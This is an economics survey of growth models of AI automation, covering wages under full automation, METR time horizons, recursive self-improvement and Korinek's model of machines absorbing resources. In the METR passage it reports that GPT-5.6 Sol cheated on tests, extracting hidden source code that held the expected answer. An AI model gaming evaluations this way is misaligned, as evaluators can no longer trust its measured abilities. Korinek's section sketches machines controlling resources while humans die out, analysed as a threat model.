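In the baseline AGI scenario, a government planner who wants the fastest wage growth lets automation run freely for 14 years and then slows it down. Wages keep growing instead of collapsing, but the share of potential output lost eventually approaches 100%. Because households in the model own all the capital, their total income would have been larger without the policy. The policy makes sense only if many people own little capital, a case the model leaves out.

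### Wages measured in computing power

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) keeps the idea of tasks but gives each kind of work its own requirement for computing power, or compute. A computer needs α units of compute to do one unit of work that a person could do. Until someone knows how to automate the work, α is infinite. Restrepo defines AGI as the point when α is finite for every kind of work. Automation is then possible but not always worthwhile, because compute is scarce and firms may have better uses for it.

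He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, has to grow if the economy is to keep growing. Supplementary work, perhaps live performance or hospitality, can stay at a fixed amount without limiting growth. As compute grows without limit, firms automate all the bottleneck work, because otherwise the economy would have ever more of some essential things and a fixed amount of others. They may leave some supplementary work to people permanently.

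If all work is of the bottleneck kind, output ends up as

Y = A × (Q + human compute)

where Q is the stock of compute, A is now the output from one unit of it, and human compute is the amount it would take to replace everybody's work. Before AGI, people and computers may multiply each other's output. Afterwards, their contributions simply add up.

Suppose one unit of compute yields $1 of output an hour, and it takes 50 units to do what one worker does. Her wage is $50 an hour, because employing her frees 50 units for other uses. With 100 such workers and 5,000 units of compute, output is $10,000 an hour and the labour share is 50%. If compute grows to 495,000 units, output rises to $500,000 an hour, but the wage is still $50 and the labour share falls to 1%. People in supplementary work also earn less than the compute needed to replace them would cost, which is why firms haven't replaced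 them.

Restrepo's figures suggest that the labour share could take a while to fall. He puts the human brain at 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and all the world's computers at about 10^21. If replacing a person takes as much compute as a brain, replacing eight billion people would take at least 80,000 times the world's present computing power. If computing power doubled every year, it would reach the required level in 16 to 23 years, and the labour share could still be as high as a half at that point. The share would then keep falling as computing power grew, possibly to the long-run total of 10^54 operations a second that Restrepo cites.

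His most hopeful result is that total wages in the AGI economy are never lower than before AGI. Workers could move to a zone without AGI and produce what they used to, so competitive firms must pay them, as a group, at least that much.

The strongest objection, made by Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) in *Discussion*, is that Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, whereas today's economy is already heavily automated. In Korinek and Suh's formula, the wage is 0.50 both with no automation and with full automation, so workers end up no worse off than at the beginning, as Restrepo's result requires. But today's wage is 1.40, so full automation would cut it by almost two thirds. Workers could not avoid this loss by moving to a separate zone, because other people own the machines that make their labour valuable.

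Thompson and colleagues also object that land, minerals and energy may limit output. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if the zone must compete with the AGI economy for them. He replies that the combined income from wages and land would still rise, which helps workers who own land.

The path of wages to their final level depends on what constrains automation. If the constraint is compute, firms automate a task only when doing so becomes cheap enough. Wages for a skill dip while firms automate one of its tasks, then recover, and reach their final level without a sudden fall. If the constraint is knowing how to automate, compute is already plentiful when a method arrives, so firms adopt it at once. When they automate the last task of a skill, its wage drops suddenly to the value of the compute needed to do the same work. Korinek and Suh's wage collapse is closer to this second path,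 because their machines can do a task as well as a person as soon as the automation limit I reaches it.

### The human task list as a ceiling

Both models cover only work that people can do. Korinek and Suh's index can keep growing after it passes the most complex human task, but further growth has no effect. Restrepo assigns every kind of work to some human skill, so his economy contains no work that only a machine could do.

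Counting each unit of capital as one worker makes the period before full automation look worse for workers than it need be. If each unit instead does the work of ten, the formula gives a wage of 6.9 rather than 0.62 when capital is 4.6 and machines can do 80% of tasks. The wage reaches its lowest level when machines can do 98% of tasks, rather than 82%. Machines that far outperform people at some tasks benefit whoever does the others. But once machines can do everything, the wage is 0.50 in both cases, so it eventually falls much further when each unit does the work of ten.

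Uneven progress also affects wages in Restrepo's model. If every kind of work needed a tenth of the compute, wages would not change, because a unit of compute would produce ten times as much. But if only one worker's job needed a tenth of the compute to replicate, her wage would fall by up to nine tenths. Restrepo rules out such changes in the long run by assuming that each α converges to a constant.

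Work that no person can do could raise or lower wages. A machine might design materials that make everything else more productive. That would raise A and therefore wages in both models, even after full automation. The work might also use up land and energy, which would lower wages, as in Korinek and Suh's case with a fixed resource. To find out which effect is larger, an economist would have to add such work to the list of tasks and specify the resources it needs.

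### Does progress run at a constant rate?

Korinek and Suh's index grows at a constant rate. Restrepo assumes only that compute keeps growing, but he uses a constant rate when he adds scientific research. Neither model explains where this growth comes from, and Thompson and colleagues think this omission hides the most important part of the transition. Processor performance per dollar improved by 48% a year in 1994–2004 but by only 8% a year in 2008–2013. For language models between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms had the same effect as a 22,000-fold increase in compute, while more efficient hardware contributed a 45-fold increase. Growing investment accounted for most of the rest. Investment depends on expected profits, so it could slow down or speed up with the economy.

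The research group METR publishes the best-known record of AI progress on tasks, a web page titled *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR times human experts on software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI systems. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, at which the system is expected to succeed half the time. For models released between 2019 and March 2025, exponential growth fitted the data much better than a straight line or an ever-accelerating curve did, which gives some support for a constant g.

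But the rate depends on which years and tasks go into the fit. Using the larger set of tasks it released in January 2026, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196.5 days over the whole series and 130.8 days from 2023 onwards. With the older set, the estimate from 2023 onwards was 165.3 days. Over five years, a doubling time of 196.5 days multiplies the time horizon by about 630, and one of 130.8 days multiplies it by about 16,000. A 16-hour horizon would grow to about five years of full-time work at the slower rate and more than a century at the faster one.

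The newest models are also the hardest to measure. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. He concludes that the recent acceleration may be a statistical artefact. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, but only five of the 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate ranges from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how the testers count runs in which the model cheated. METR (2026) describes one such run, in which the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

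In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. The models did worse on work that required judgement. Testers asked them to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the results useful.

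Even a precise time horizon would measure something different from Korinek and Suh's automation index. The index measures a task's complexity by the computing a machine needs, which often has little to do with how long a person takes. Adding up a long column of figures takes a person a while and a computer almost no time, whereas recognising a face is the other way round. The index also assumes that machines can do every task below a certain complexity and none above it, but real systems have no such clear limit. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on about a third and has mixed results on the rest.

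The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. It also warns that an 8-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do a professional's day of work, because the human testers were new to each task, as a recent hire would be. The wage equations depend on the share of all tasks in the economy that machines can do. Calculating that share from a time horizon also requires λ, the rate at which human tasks become less common as they get harder, which none of these tests measures.

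The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a newer measure that comes closer to the cost that matters in Restrepo's model. This "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an AI system and a person achieve the same improvement. The test was a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which human contributors spent about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The six AI models tested had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300, and each was a better buy than a person only at budgets below its horizon. Restrepo's α is a single number for each kind of work, but in this test the cost of replacing a person depends on how much progress the buyer wants.

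There is also some reason to doubt that the rate comes from outside the economy. Newsroom America mentions another, heavily redacted study by the same group, which claimed that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. If so, g depends partly on how capable the machines already are.

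## Growth models in which the economy itself improves its machines

If AI speeds up AI research, an economist can't choose the growth rate of Korinek and Suh's automation index in advance. A growth model can instead produce that rate through a loop in which output funds computing power and research, these improve the machines, and better machines raise output and speed up research. Hanson's learning-by-doing variant had a crude version of this loop, in which experience improved technology without anyone doing research. Later models include an equation for research, so they drop the static-capability assumption.

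Such a loop need not run away. It does so only if each round of improvement pays for a larger one.

### How ideas lead to more ideas

Growth economists usually describe research with an idea-production equation:

New ideas per year = q × R^λ × Q^φ

Q is the stock of useful ideas, and R is the resources that go into research, such as people, laboratories and computers. The exponent λ measures how much an increase in research adds, and is below one if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ measures how existing ideas affect the search for new ones, and is positive if old ideas help and negative if the easy discoveries come first. The constant q only sets the units.

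Dividing by Q gives the growth rate of ideas, q × R^λ × Q^(φ − 1). In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) set λ at 1 and φ at −2, based on earlier evidence that ideas get harder to find. The growth rate is then proportional to R/Q³. Each time the stock of ideas doubles, research needs eight times the resources to keep ideas growing at the same rate.

Now suppose that better ideas also increase R, because they raise the output that pays for research or because machines do some of the research. If doubling Q multiplies R by four, growth halves. If it multiplies R by eight, growth stays constant, and if it multiplies R by sixteen, growth doubles. In general, if 1% more ideas raises research resources by m%, growth accelerates when

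λm + φ > 1

With Jones and Tonetti's values, the equation reaches infinite output at a finite date if m is above 3. No economy will produce infinite output, so this result means that some limit missing from the model would constrain it. If m is below 3, growth slows unless something outside the loop, such as a rising population, keeps adding resources. Davidson and colleagues, in World Commerce Review, describe the condition as a contest between diminishing returns and self-improvement.

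### A tenfold improvement that adds nothing

Machines can improve enormously without raising output much, and most of the disagreement about explosive growth is about how often this happens.

Suppose a firm can do enough lifting and planning to make 100 products a day. Each product needs both, and more of one cannot make up for a lack of the other. If the firm's lifting machines become ten times as good, it can lift enough for 1,000 products but still plan only enough for 100, so it still makes 100. Making the lifting machines another ten times better would not increase output either.

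The firm gains something if it can move workers from lifting to planning. If it has 100 workers, 50 on each task, and each pair of lifter and planner makes one product, its output is 50. When lifting becomes ten times as productive, about nine lifters can keep up with 91 planners, and output rises to about 91. Even if lifting needed no workers, output could only double, to 100.

Most tasks are not such strict complements. Jones and Tonetti give a formula for what happens to output if machines become infinitely productive at some tasks while the output of all the others stays the same:

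New output / old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here s is the share of GDP that went to the tasks before they were perfected, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Software makes up about 2% of US GDP. Making it infinitely productive raises GDP by 2% if σ is 0.5, and by less than 1% if σ is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer. They also consider perfecting all human cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP. That raises GDP by less than a fifth if σ is 0.3, but more than triples it if σ is 0.75.

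The gains are small partly because the calculation holds the other tasks fixed. Perfecting all cognitive work would free half the workforce. If those people moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as anyone, the same production function with σ at 0.3 would give a gain of nearly 50%, even without new capital. That is much more than a fifth, but still modest given infinite productivity in cognitive work.

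Jones and Tonetti choose a low σ because it should be even lower than the elasticity between capital and labour, which is already low in most estimates. They also cite computers, whose share of US business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently, even though a chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. A low elasticity would produce a fall of this kind. This evidence is fairly persuasive for the computers of the past, which did only part of most jobs, but less so for machines that can take over the complementary parts as well.

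### Growth with a shrinking list of human tasks

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) presents a growth model centred on the bottleneck. The model's production function is a more general version of Korinek and Suh's, with all tasks as complements.

In this model, automation acts like an improvement in labour and a dilution of capital. It concentrates workers in fewer tasks, so each of those tasks gets more labour, and spreads machines over more tasks, so each of those gets less capital.

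Suppose firms automate 1% of the remaining human tasks each year. After 70 years, people have half as many tasks left. With an elasticity of 0.5, each worker then contributes as much as four did before, because there are twice as many people on each task and half as many tasks that depend on them. Output therefore grows about 2% a year, provided capital keeps pace. This growth can continue indefinitely, even though people eventually do almost none of the tasks.

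The labour share need not fall to zero either. In one of Aghion and colleagues' simulations, it settles at around two thirds. Automated goods keep getting cheaper, but people don't buy proportionally more of them, so spending shifts towards whatever still needs human work. The economist William Baumol described this effect, now called the cost disease, in 1967. It explains how agriculture could become far more productive while shrinking as a share of GDP.

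However, automation moves tasks from labour to capital, which raises the capital share. Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that economists don't know enough about how automation responds to research to tell which effect will be larger. Their model of production assumes a pace of automation and doesn't explain it.

The loop appears when machines also do research. Designing experiments, running them and interpreting the results are complements too, so if machines do all but one of these steps, discovery can go only as fast as people do the remaining one. Aghion and colleagues conclude that this can prevent explosive growth. If machines can do every task in both production and research, more output pays for more machine researchers, and growth can explode even with a constant population. They also describe how AI could slow growth if some research still needs people and AI makes it easier for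 rivals to take an innovator's business, since people may then invest less in innovation.

### GATE's loop from investment to automation

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) calculates that schedule instead of taking it from outside the model. It is an online simulation of the world economy with three linked modules, and users can change its assumptions.

The AI development module turns investment into effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for the quality of the algorithms. The investment buys chips, chip factories and data centres, and pays for research into hardware and software. Effective compute rises twelvefold if the number of chips doubles, each chip becomes twice as fast, and better algorithms triple what each calculation achieves.

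The automation module splits effective compute between training AI systems and running them. More training widens the range of tasks AI can do, while more compute for running the systems adds "digital workers" for the tasks they can already do.

The macroeconomic module combines digital workers, people and ordinary capital to produce output. Some of that output is reinvested in AI, and the cycle repeats.

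A small scenario with invented numbers shows why the split between training and running matters. It uses Korinek and Suh's simpler formula instead of GATE's equations. At the start, 20 digital workers do 20% of tasks and 80 people do the rest. The elasticity is 0.5, there is no ordinary capital, and output is 100.

| After the number of digital workers rises to 200 | Output |
|---|---|
| AI still does 20% of tasks | 122 |
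| AI does 30% of tasks, and displaced people leave the workforce | 134 |
| AI does 30% of tasks, and displaced people move to other tasks | 152 |

Increasing the number of digital workers tenfold raises output by only 22% if they can do nothing new. Extending them to another tenth of tasks more than doubles that gain, as long as the displaced people find other work. GATE lets users assume either that all displaced workers find other work or that none do.

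Capital takes no time to build in Hanson's model or in Korinek and Suh's. *GATE* also addresses this weakness, by making fast investment cost more than slow investment, both for computers and for other capital. Users can limit how efficient hardware can become or add an input in fixed supply, such as land. They can also make investors uncertain about how much compute automation requires, which should make them more cautious.

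Some of GATE's simplifications would tend to make growth too fast and others too slow. It leaves out shortages of training data, which could delay automation, but also all productivity growth that doesn't come from AI. It also assumes a fixed list of tasks.

A more basic limitation is that one benevolent planner makes every investment decision to maximise a typical household's consumption. The digital workers therefore work entirely for people, and nobody owns more of them than anyone else. This is a particularly strong form of the fixed-goal assumption. It also means that GATE estimates how much investment would be worthwhile under the chosen settings, which may be far from what companies and governments would invest.

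### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti try to estimate the strength of the loop from history. They start with growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more capital and labour don't explain. It averaged 1.2% a year in the US private business sector from 1950 to 2023.

They estimate that machines got better at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people got better at theirs. Capital earned 35% of income, so this lead contributed about 1.3 points (0.35 × 3.6) to annual productivity growth, slightly more than the 1.2% total. People's improvement at individual tasks and all other sources of productivity growth together contributed roughly nothing.

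The share of growth that came from automation depends on what counts as automation. When a firm replaces a person with a machine when both cost the same, the switch saves nothing. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving and the person would not have improved much. Jones and Tonetti therefore estimate that if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did, at least 87% of productivity growth would have disappeared. For individual industries, with automation stopped in 1987, the loss ranges from 20% in computers to 57% in motor vehicles. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of Jones and Tonetti's February talk, puts automation's contribution to past growth at "around half".

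The 87% figure is fragile for another reason. No official statistics record what share of tasks firms have automated, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated each one by each decade. By this measure, machines did a third of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If the true rate of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported, the machines' minimum lead over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The estimates also changed between drafts. In the January 2026 draft, the minimum lead was 5 points, and stopping automation in 1950 would have eliminated essentially all productivity growth. The figures here come from the March draft, which is still marked preliminary.

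ChatGPT's instructions also restricted the list to tasks that people could do and that already existed in 1950. In the model, new technology means a better way to do an old task, as when farmers went from tilling by hand to using an ox and then a tractor with satellite navigation. The model drops only half of the human-parity assumption, because a machine can count as more and more workers over time but never does anything that people couldn't.

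### Two projections from the same history

In Jones and Tonetti's model of future growth, the economy spends a constant share of output on research. The resulting ideas improve both machines and people, but machines improve much faster. As machines improve, firms automate more tasks, which raises output and pays for more research.

In one version of the model, machines improve at a rate that matches private business as a whole, on the assumption that AI continues past automation. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

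| | Machines improve as in private business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Lead over people's improvement | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Long-run rise in output per person from 1% more ideas | 2.85% | 6.2% |
| Growth at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Growth later | 2.5% in 2075 | almost 10% in 2040 |
| Eventual outcome if the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero | steady growth of 19% a year | infinite income before 2060 |

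The second row shows why the outcomes differ. Research resources rise with output, so these percentages serve as m in the condition for acceleration, which requires m to be above 3. The percentage is just under 3 for the private business economy and well over 3 for the computer-like economy.

If m is just below 3, long-run growth is still very high, because population growth adds to a loop that almost sustains itself. Jones and Tonetti's formula for the long-run growth rate is Φn/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth of 1% a year and Φ is m/3. If m is 2.85, Φ is 0.95 and growth is 19% a year. If m is 2.7, growth is 9%. Nobody can measure m precisely enough to tell these cases apart, so the 19% deserves little weight.

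In the private business version, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant, whether machines eventually do every task or people always keep 3% of them. If people keep 3%, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work. But the two paths are almost identical for 75 years, so we couldn't tell from steady growth over the next few decades which one we were on.

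The computer-industry version is meant to show that even a very strong feedback loop takes decades to produce explosive growth while people still do some essential tasks. It can't be a forecast from today, because it starts with growth at twice the actual rate. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) disputes how long people will keep doing those tasks. The post gives growth in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario as 13% by 2040, which suggests that the numbers have changed again since March. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%, believing that automation will come sooner. The dispute is mostly about when machines will take over the last essential tasks, which growth accounts since 1950 can't settle.

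AI could become dangerous quickly even if economic growth stays slow. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that raising output requires improving nearly every task in production, but disrupting one task can be enough to do great harm. An AI that is superhuman only at software could add little to GDP and still help someone attack the financial system.

### Is AI research close to sustaining its own acceleration?

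In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) apply the idea-production equation to AI research alone. People use "recursive self-improvement" for anything from AI helping with its own development to AI doing all of it. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask whether progress could keep accelerating without growth in the number of researchers, chips or other outside inputs.

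The model measures AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score based on many tests. In its calibration, algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, which adds roughly seven points to the index. Research effort has also tripled each year, which suggests that repeating the gain at the same speed takes three times as much effort. The loop sustains itself if seven extra points can supply that increase without more people or chips, which would require each point to raise research productivity by at least 15%.

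Their rough estimate since the arrival of coding agents is 9%. At that rate, seven points would not quite double research productivity, which needs to triple. On these numbers, AI speeds up research, but progress would still slow down if the outside inputs stopped growing.

The gap between 9% and 15% is smaller than the uncertainty in the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. With everything else unchanged, that would lower the threshold to about 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months. This implies that research effort has recently grown faster than they assumed, which raises the threshold.

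Another way to estimate the productivity gain is to multiply γ, which measures how much a better AI researcher is worth compared with more copies of the existing one, by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues put γ at 0.15 to 0.3. If γ is 0.3, the share would have to be about half to reach the threshold. If it is 0.15, even spending the entire budget on running AI researchers would fall just short. No public data exist on the actual share.

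In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. Their estimate also covers only the loop's present strength, which seems to be increasing.

Bottlenecks can occur inside AI research too. In 2024, OpenAI used about 90% of its research compute for experiments and other work apart from the final training runs. An AI that thinks of ten times as many experiments won't speed up research tenfold without enough chips to run them. Some improvements also have low limits. If a program uses half of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect progress in spurts, in which AI quickly improves the parts of the research process that it is good at and is then held up by the rest.

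A spurt could also speed up AI research while changing little in the rest of the economy. This could happen if AI became much better at optimising algorithms, where a computer can check the result, but not much better at work that is hard to check. In GATE, by contrast, more effective compute always widens the range of tasks that AI can do, up to full automation.

### What AI companies report about their own research

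Most of the direct evidence comes from the companies that build the systems. Technical workers in a METR survey said that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's staff estimated a gain of about fourfold from Claude Mythos Preview. Both figures are workers' estimates of their own productivity. Cunningham and colleagues find the size of the gains hard to interpret but think the upward trend is clear.

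Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a change from chatbots that wrote short snippets to agents that write and edit whole files. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, a DeepLearning.AI article about the same report, Claude wrote 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the preview of its coding tool. Code merged per engineer per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic reported all of these figures itself.

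Producing eight times as much code doesn't necessarily increase research output by the same factor. Suppose a researcher spends a third of her time writing code. If AI wrote it instantly, she could do at most 50% more research, because the rest of her work would take as long as before. Some of the extra code may also be code nobody would have bothered to write by hand.

Anthropic's figures for September 2026 fit this pattern. The company reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, but found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. Anthropic's own models rated how much of the work Claude led, and people still supervised that work. Anthropic sells AI, so it has little commercial reason to understate the effect, but this is still one company's assessment of itself, and nobody outside can check it.

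OpenAI has published data showing that its median researcher went from using almost no paid AI in February to about $600 worth a day by late August (chart reproduced in Willison 2026). Willison guesses that the sharpest rise came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The data don't measure how much more the researchers discover by using AI.

An outside test gives more reason for caution. METR based its expenditure horizon on a contest to train a small language model quickly, which, according to The Decoder, had produced a 33-fold speedup over 82 improvements. METR started its six AI models near the end of this sequence, after people had found the easier gains, and the models added little. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare a research agent to a robot that helps to pick apples. If the robot can reach only the low branches,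 it will help much more in a fresh orchard than in one that people have already picked. So the same AI can look like a strong or a weak researcher depending on how much work people did first. The tendency to find easier ideas first is also why φ is negative in the idea-production equation.

### When automation changes what people can do

All these models let machines improve through investment, but they treat human skill much more simply. Jones and Tonetti assume that people's work improves by 0.5% a year, a number they chose by introspection. If people keep some essential tasks, that rate eventually determines how fast the whole economy grows, so it matters whether automation changes it.

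Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, argues that automation could lower long-run growth. In his model, people spend 20 years as novices and 20 as experts. Novices do routine work alongside experts and accept low wages because they learn from what they see. They also come up with their own ideas. When a novice becomes an expert, her skill equals that of the best expert she worked with or the quality of her own idea, whichever is higher. Long-run growth therefore comes from new ideas and from the best methods spreading from one generation to the next.

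If a machine can do the routine work more cheaply, an expert has less reason to hire a novice. The expert gains immediately, but people who would have learned from that novice decades later lose out. Novices start with no wealth and can't pay for their training up front, so the market automates more entry-level work than is best for society. If machines are very cheap, so few novices learn from experts that practical knowledge erodes and growth eventually stops.

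Ide estimates the loss with the formula

Fall in annual growth = 100 × (1 + g) × (1 − (1 − a × x^(1/θ))^(θ/T))

The result is in percentage points. Here g is the initial growth rate of 2%, a is the share of entry-level tasks that machines take over, and x is the share of growth that comes from people learning from each other, which Ide puts at 65%. T is the length of each career stage, 20 years, and θ, set at 0.5, measures how much experts differ in skill.

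Growth falls by about 0.05 percentage points a year if machines take over 5% of entry-level tasks, and by about 0.35 points if they take over 30%. Ide compares these losses with other economists' forecasts of the immediate gains from AI. In the 5% case, a one-off gain of 0.71% disappears within 15 years, and output in 2100 is 2.7% lower than without AI. In the 30% case, a one-off gain of 7% disappears within 20 years, and output in 2100 is about 14% lower.

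These results illustrate one mechanism, since Ide deliberately leaves out any help that AI gives to innovation. He also assumes that AI adoption only replaces junior workers. As support, he cites a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which employment of early-career workers in the most exposed occupations fell by about 13%. The study doesn't show that the people who missed out on those jobs will be worse experts in 20 years.

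The loss is smaller if firms later invent new junior roles. Growth then returns to its old rate, but the knowledge that a generation failed to pick up is permanently lost, and in both of Ide's cases this cancels the one-off gain. AI advisers could help experts who learned too little when they were young, but could also discourage learning through practice among novices, since they would expect to have an adviser later.

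Ide's argument is strongest if machines take over junior work but can't do what experts do. If machines soon replace experts too, it matters much less that nobody trained new ones. But if machines still can't do some expert work for decades, automating junior jobs could weaken the skills that limit growth in Jones and Tonetti's model.

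## Korinek's model of machines that use resources for themselves

In all the models so far, people get all the output, however much the machines improve. In 2018 Anton Korinek, who co-wrote the papers with Trammell and Suh, presented a model in which machines can use output for themselves.

The model exists mainly as conference slides. Korinek put most of the mathematics in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (2018), and in September he added policy options in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (2018). His university's business school explained the idea in two articles. Korinek (2025) still listed a working paper on the subject in his CV, but there seems to be no public copy, so outsiders can't check his proofs.

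### People and machines in the same terms

Economists usually treat humans as agents and machines as objects, but Korinek describes the two in parallel. Humans absorb consumption spending, supply labour, behave according to their preferences and grow in number at some rate. Machines absorb investment spending, supply capital services, behave according to their technology and also accumulate by some rule. These descriptions differ mostly in vocabulary. For example, a worker's lunch counts as consumption and a robot's new battery counts as investment, though each allows its recipient to keep working.

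Korinek therefore describes both as entities that absorb resources and supply labour. Absorption is his word for the resources that a human or a machine uses up to maintain, improve or multiply itself. The number of each kind changes according to

N′ = G(x) × N

where N is the number now, N′ is the number next period and x is what each one absorbs. In the simplest version, the number stays constant when each one absorbs the subsistence level, s. Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, gives a version for people that allows growth, in which G(x) is (1 + n) times x/s, or simply 1 + n if x is above s. With n at 1%, a population that gets everything it needs grows by 1% per period, and one that gets 90% of what it needs shrinks by about 9%.

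N is the number of units of ability, not the number of individuals, so a machine that becomes twice as capable counts as two. The same is true of people, and their education is a form of absorption.

Ordinary growth models are special cases of Korinek's model. If next year's machines equal this year's, minus wear and plus investment, the result is the usual equation for capital. Korinek adds the possibility that machines receive output. He describes their behaviour as if they maximised either a utility function or their own growth, and he treats the two descriptions as mathematically equivalent.

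### One piece of land

In Korinek's simplest example, the production function is

Y = T^α × (A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^(1 − α)

T is land, energy or anything else in fixed supply. L_h and L_m are the numbers of humans and machines, and A_h and A_m are their productivities. Humans and machines are perfect substitutes at work, as in Hanson's simplest version, but both need land. Whoever holds the land receives a fraction α of output as rent.

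Korinek gives the example in symbols, so the numbers here are illustrative and not his. Let T = 1, α = 1/2, A_h = 1 and A_m = 4, and let each human or machine need one unit of output to maintain itself. Output is then √(L_h + 4L_m).

Without machines, the human population settles at 1 (a billion, say). Output is also 1, half of it wages and half rent, and this is just enough to maintain everyone. Four billion people would produce only 2, half as much per person, so their numbers would fall.

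If machines are added and people collect all the rent, machines have only their wages to cover their upkeep. Their number grows until a machine's wage equals the one unit it needs. The wage is 2/Y, where Y is output, so it equals one when output is 2. That output maintains 1.33 humans and 0.67 machines.

If machines collect the rent instead, humans have to live on their wages. A human wage is 0.5/Y, which is far below one unit, so the human population dies out. The 4 machines produce and absorb 4 units of output.

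The technology is identical in both cases. Only the command of resources differs. The table shows these outcomes and some in between.

| Share of land rent that goes to people | Humans | Machines | Output | Human wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machines exist | 1.00 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 0.20 |
| 56% | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.0 | 0.17 |
| 29% | 0.58 | 2.92 | 3.5 | 0.14 |
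| 0% | 0 | 4.00 | 4.0 | 0.13 |

Korinek calls the set of all such stable combinations the absorption frontier (the "dynamic Malthusian frontier" in the January slides). Machines halve the human wage even in the outcome that is best for humans. The human population is larger in that outcome because people own the land and the rent has doubled.

Korinek points out that this outcome fits two legal arrangements. Either people own everything, including the machines, or the machines are "emancipated but broke", meaning they keep their wages but have nothing left after maintenance. Hanson's indebted machine was in the same position. So people lose nothing by freeing the machines in this model, as long as the machines don't also get the land.

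In the last row, four machines make four units and use all four, so nobody else needs to buy anything. This is a counterexample to the common reassurance that machines can't do without human customers.

In a Malthusian model, all gains lead to more people rather than richer ones, but people in rich countries have had fewer children as their incomes rose, so these numbers are not a population forecast. If the human population stayed at 1 and collected all the rent, each person would have 1.25 units instead of 1.

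### When machines are worth having

Machines benefit people only if they are productive enough relative to their upkeep. The condition is

(1 − α) × A_m / s_m > A_h / s_h

where s_m and s_h are what a machine and a human need to maintain themselves. With the numbers above, A_m has to be more than 2.

A machine has to be twice as productive as a person to be useful because it has no land. A person gets 0.5 in wages and 0.5 in rent, but a machine's work has to cover its whole upkeep. If A_m is 1.5, the first machine adds 0.75 to output and absorbs 1, so people lose 0.25 units by keeping it.

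An economy made up only of such machines would still support 1.5 of them, compared with one human. Machines can therefore be too unproductive to benefit people but productive enough to replace them if the machines ever hold the land. Below the threshold, machines and people compete for resources starting with the first machine.

Lowering a machine's upkeep can bring it above the threshold, just as raising its productivity can. The machine with A_m of 1.5 would be above it if it needed only half a unit to run. Further improvement above the threshold keeps helping people as long as they collect all the rent. The economy supports 2.8 humans if A_m is 10, and about 25 if it is 100. In *A Synopsis of My Work on AI and the Future of Humanity* (2018), Korinek judged the current relationship between humans and machines to be symbiotic, which puts us above the threshold.

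### The "Law of Iron Population"

Korinek's main long-run result plays on Malthus's iron law of population. Suppose that machine productivity grows without end. Then the value of human labour and the number of humans both fall towards zero, unless one of these conditions holds:

1. People keep all the land rent, so that machines never hold property beyond their own labour.
2. Machines have no use for any of the scarce resources that go into the things people consume.
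3. Human labour is essential for something that machines can't do without.

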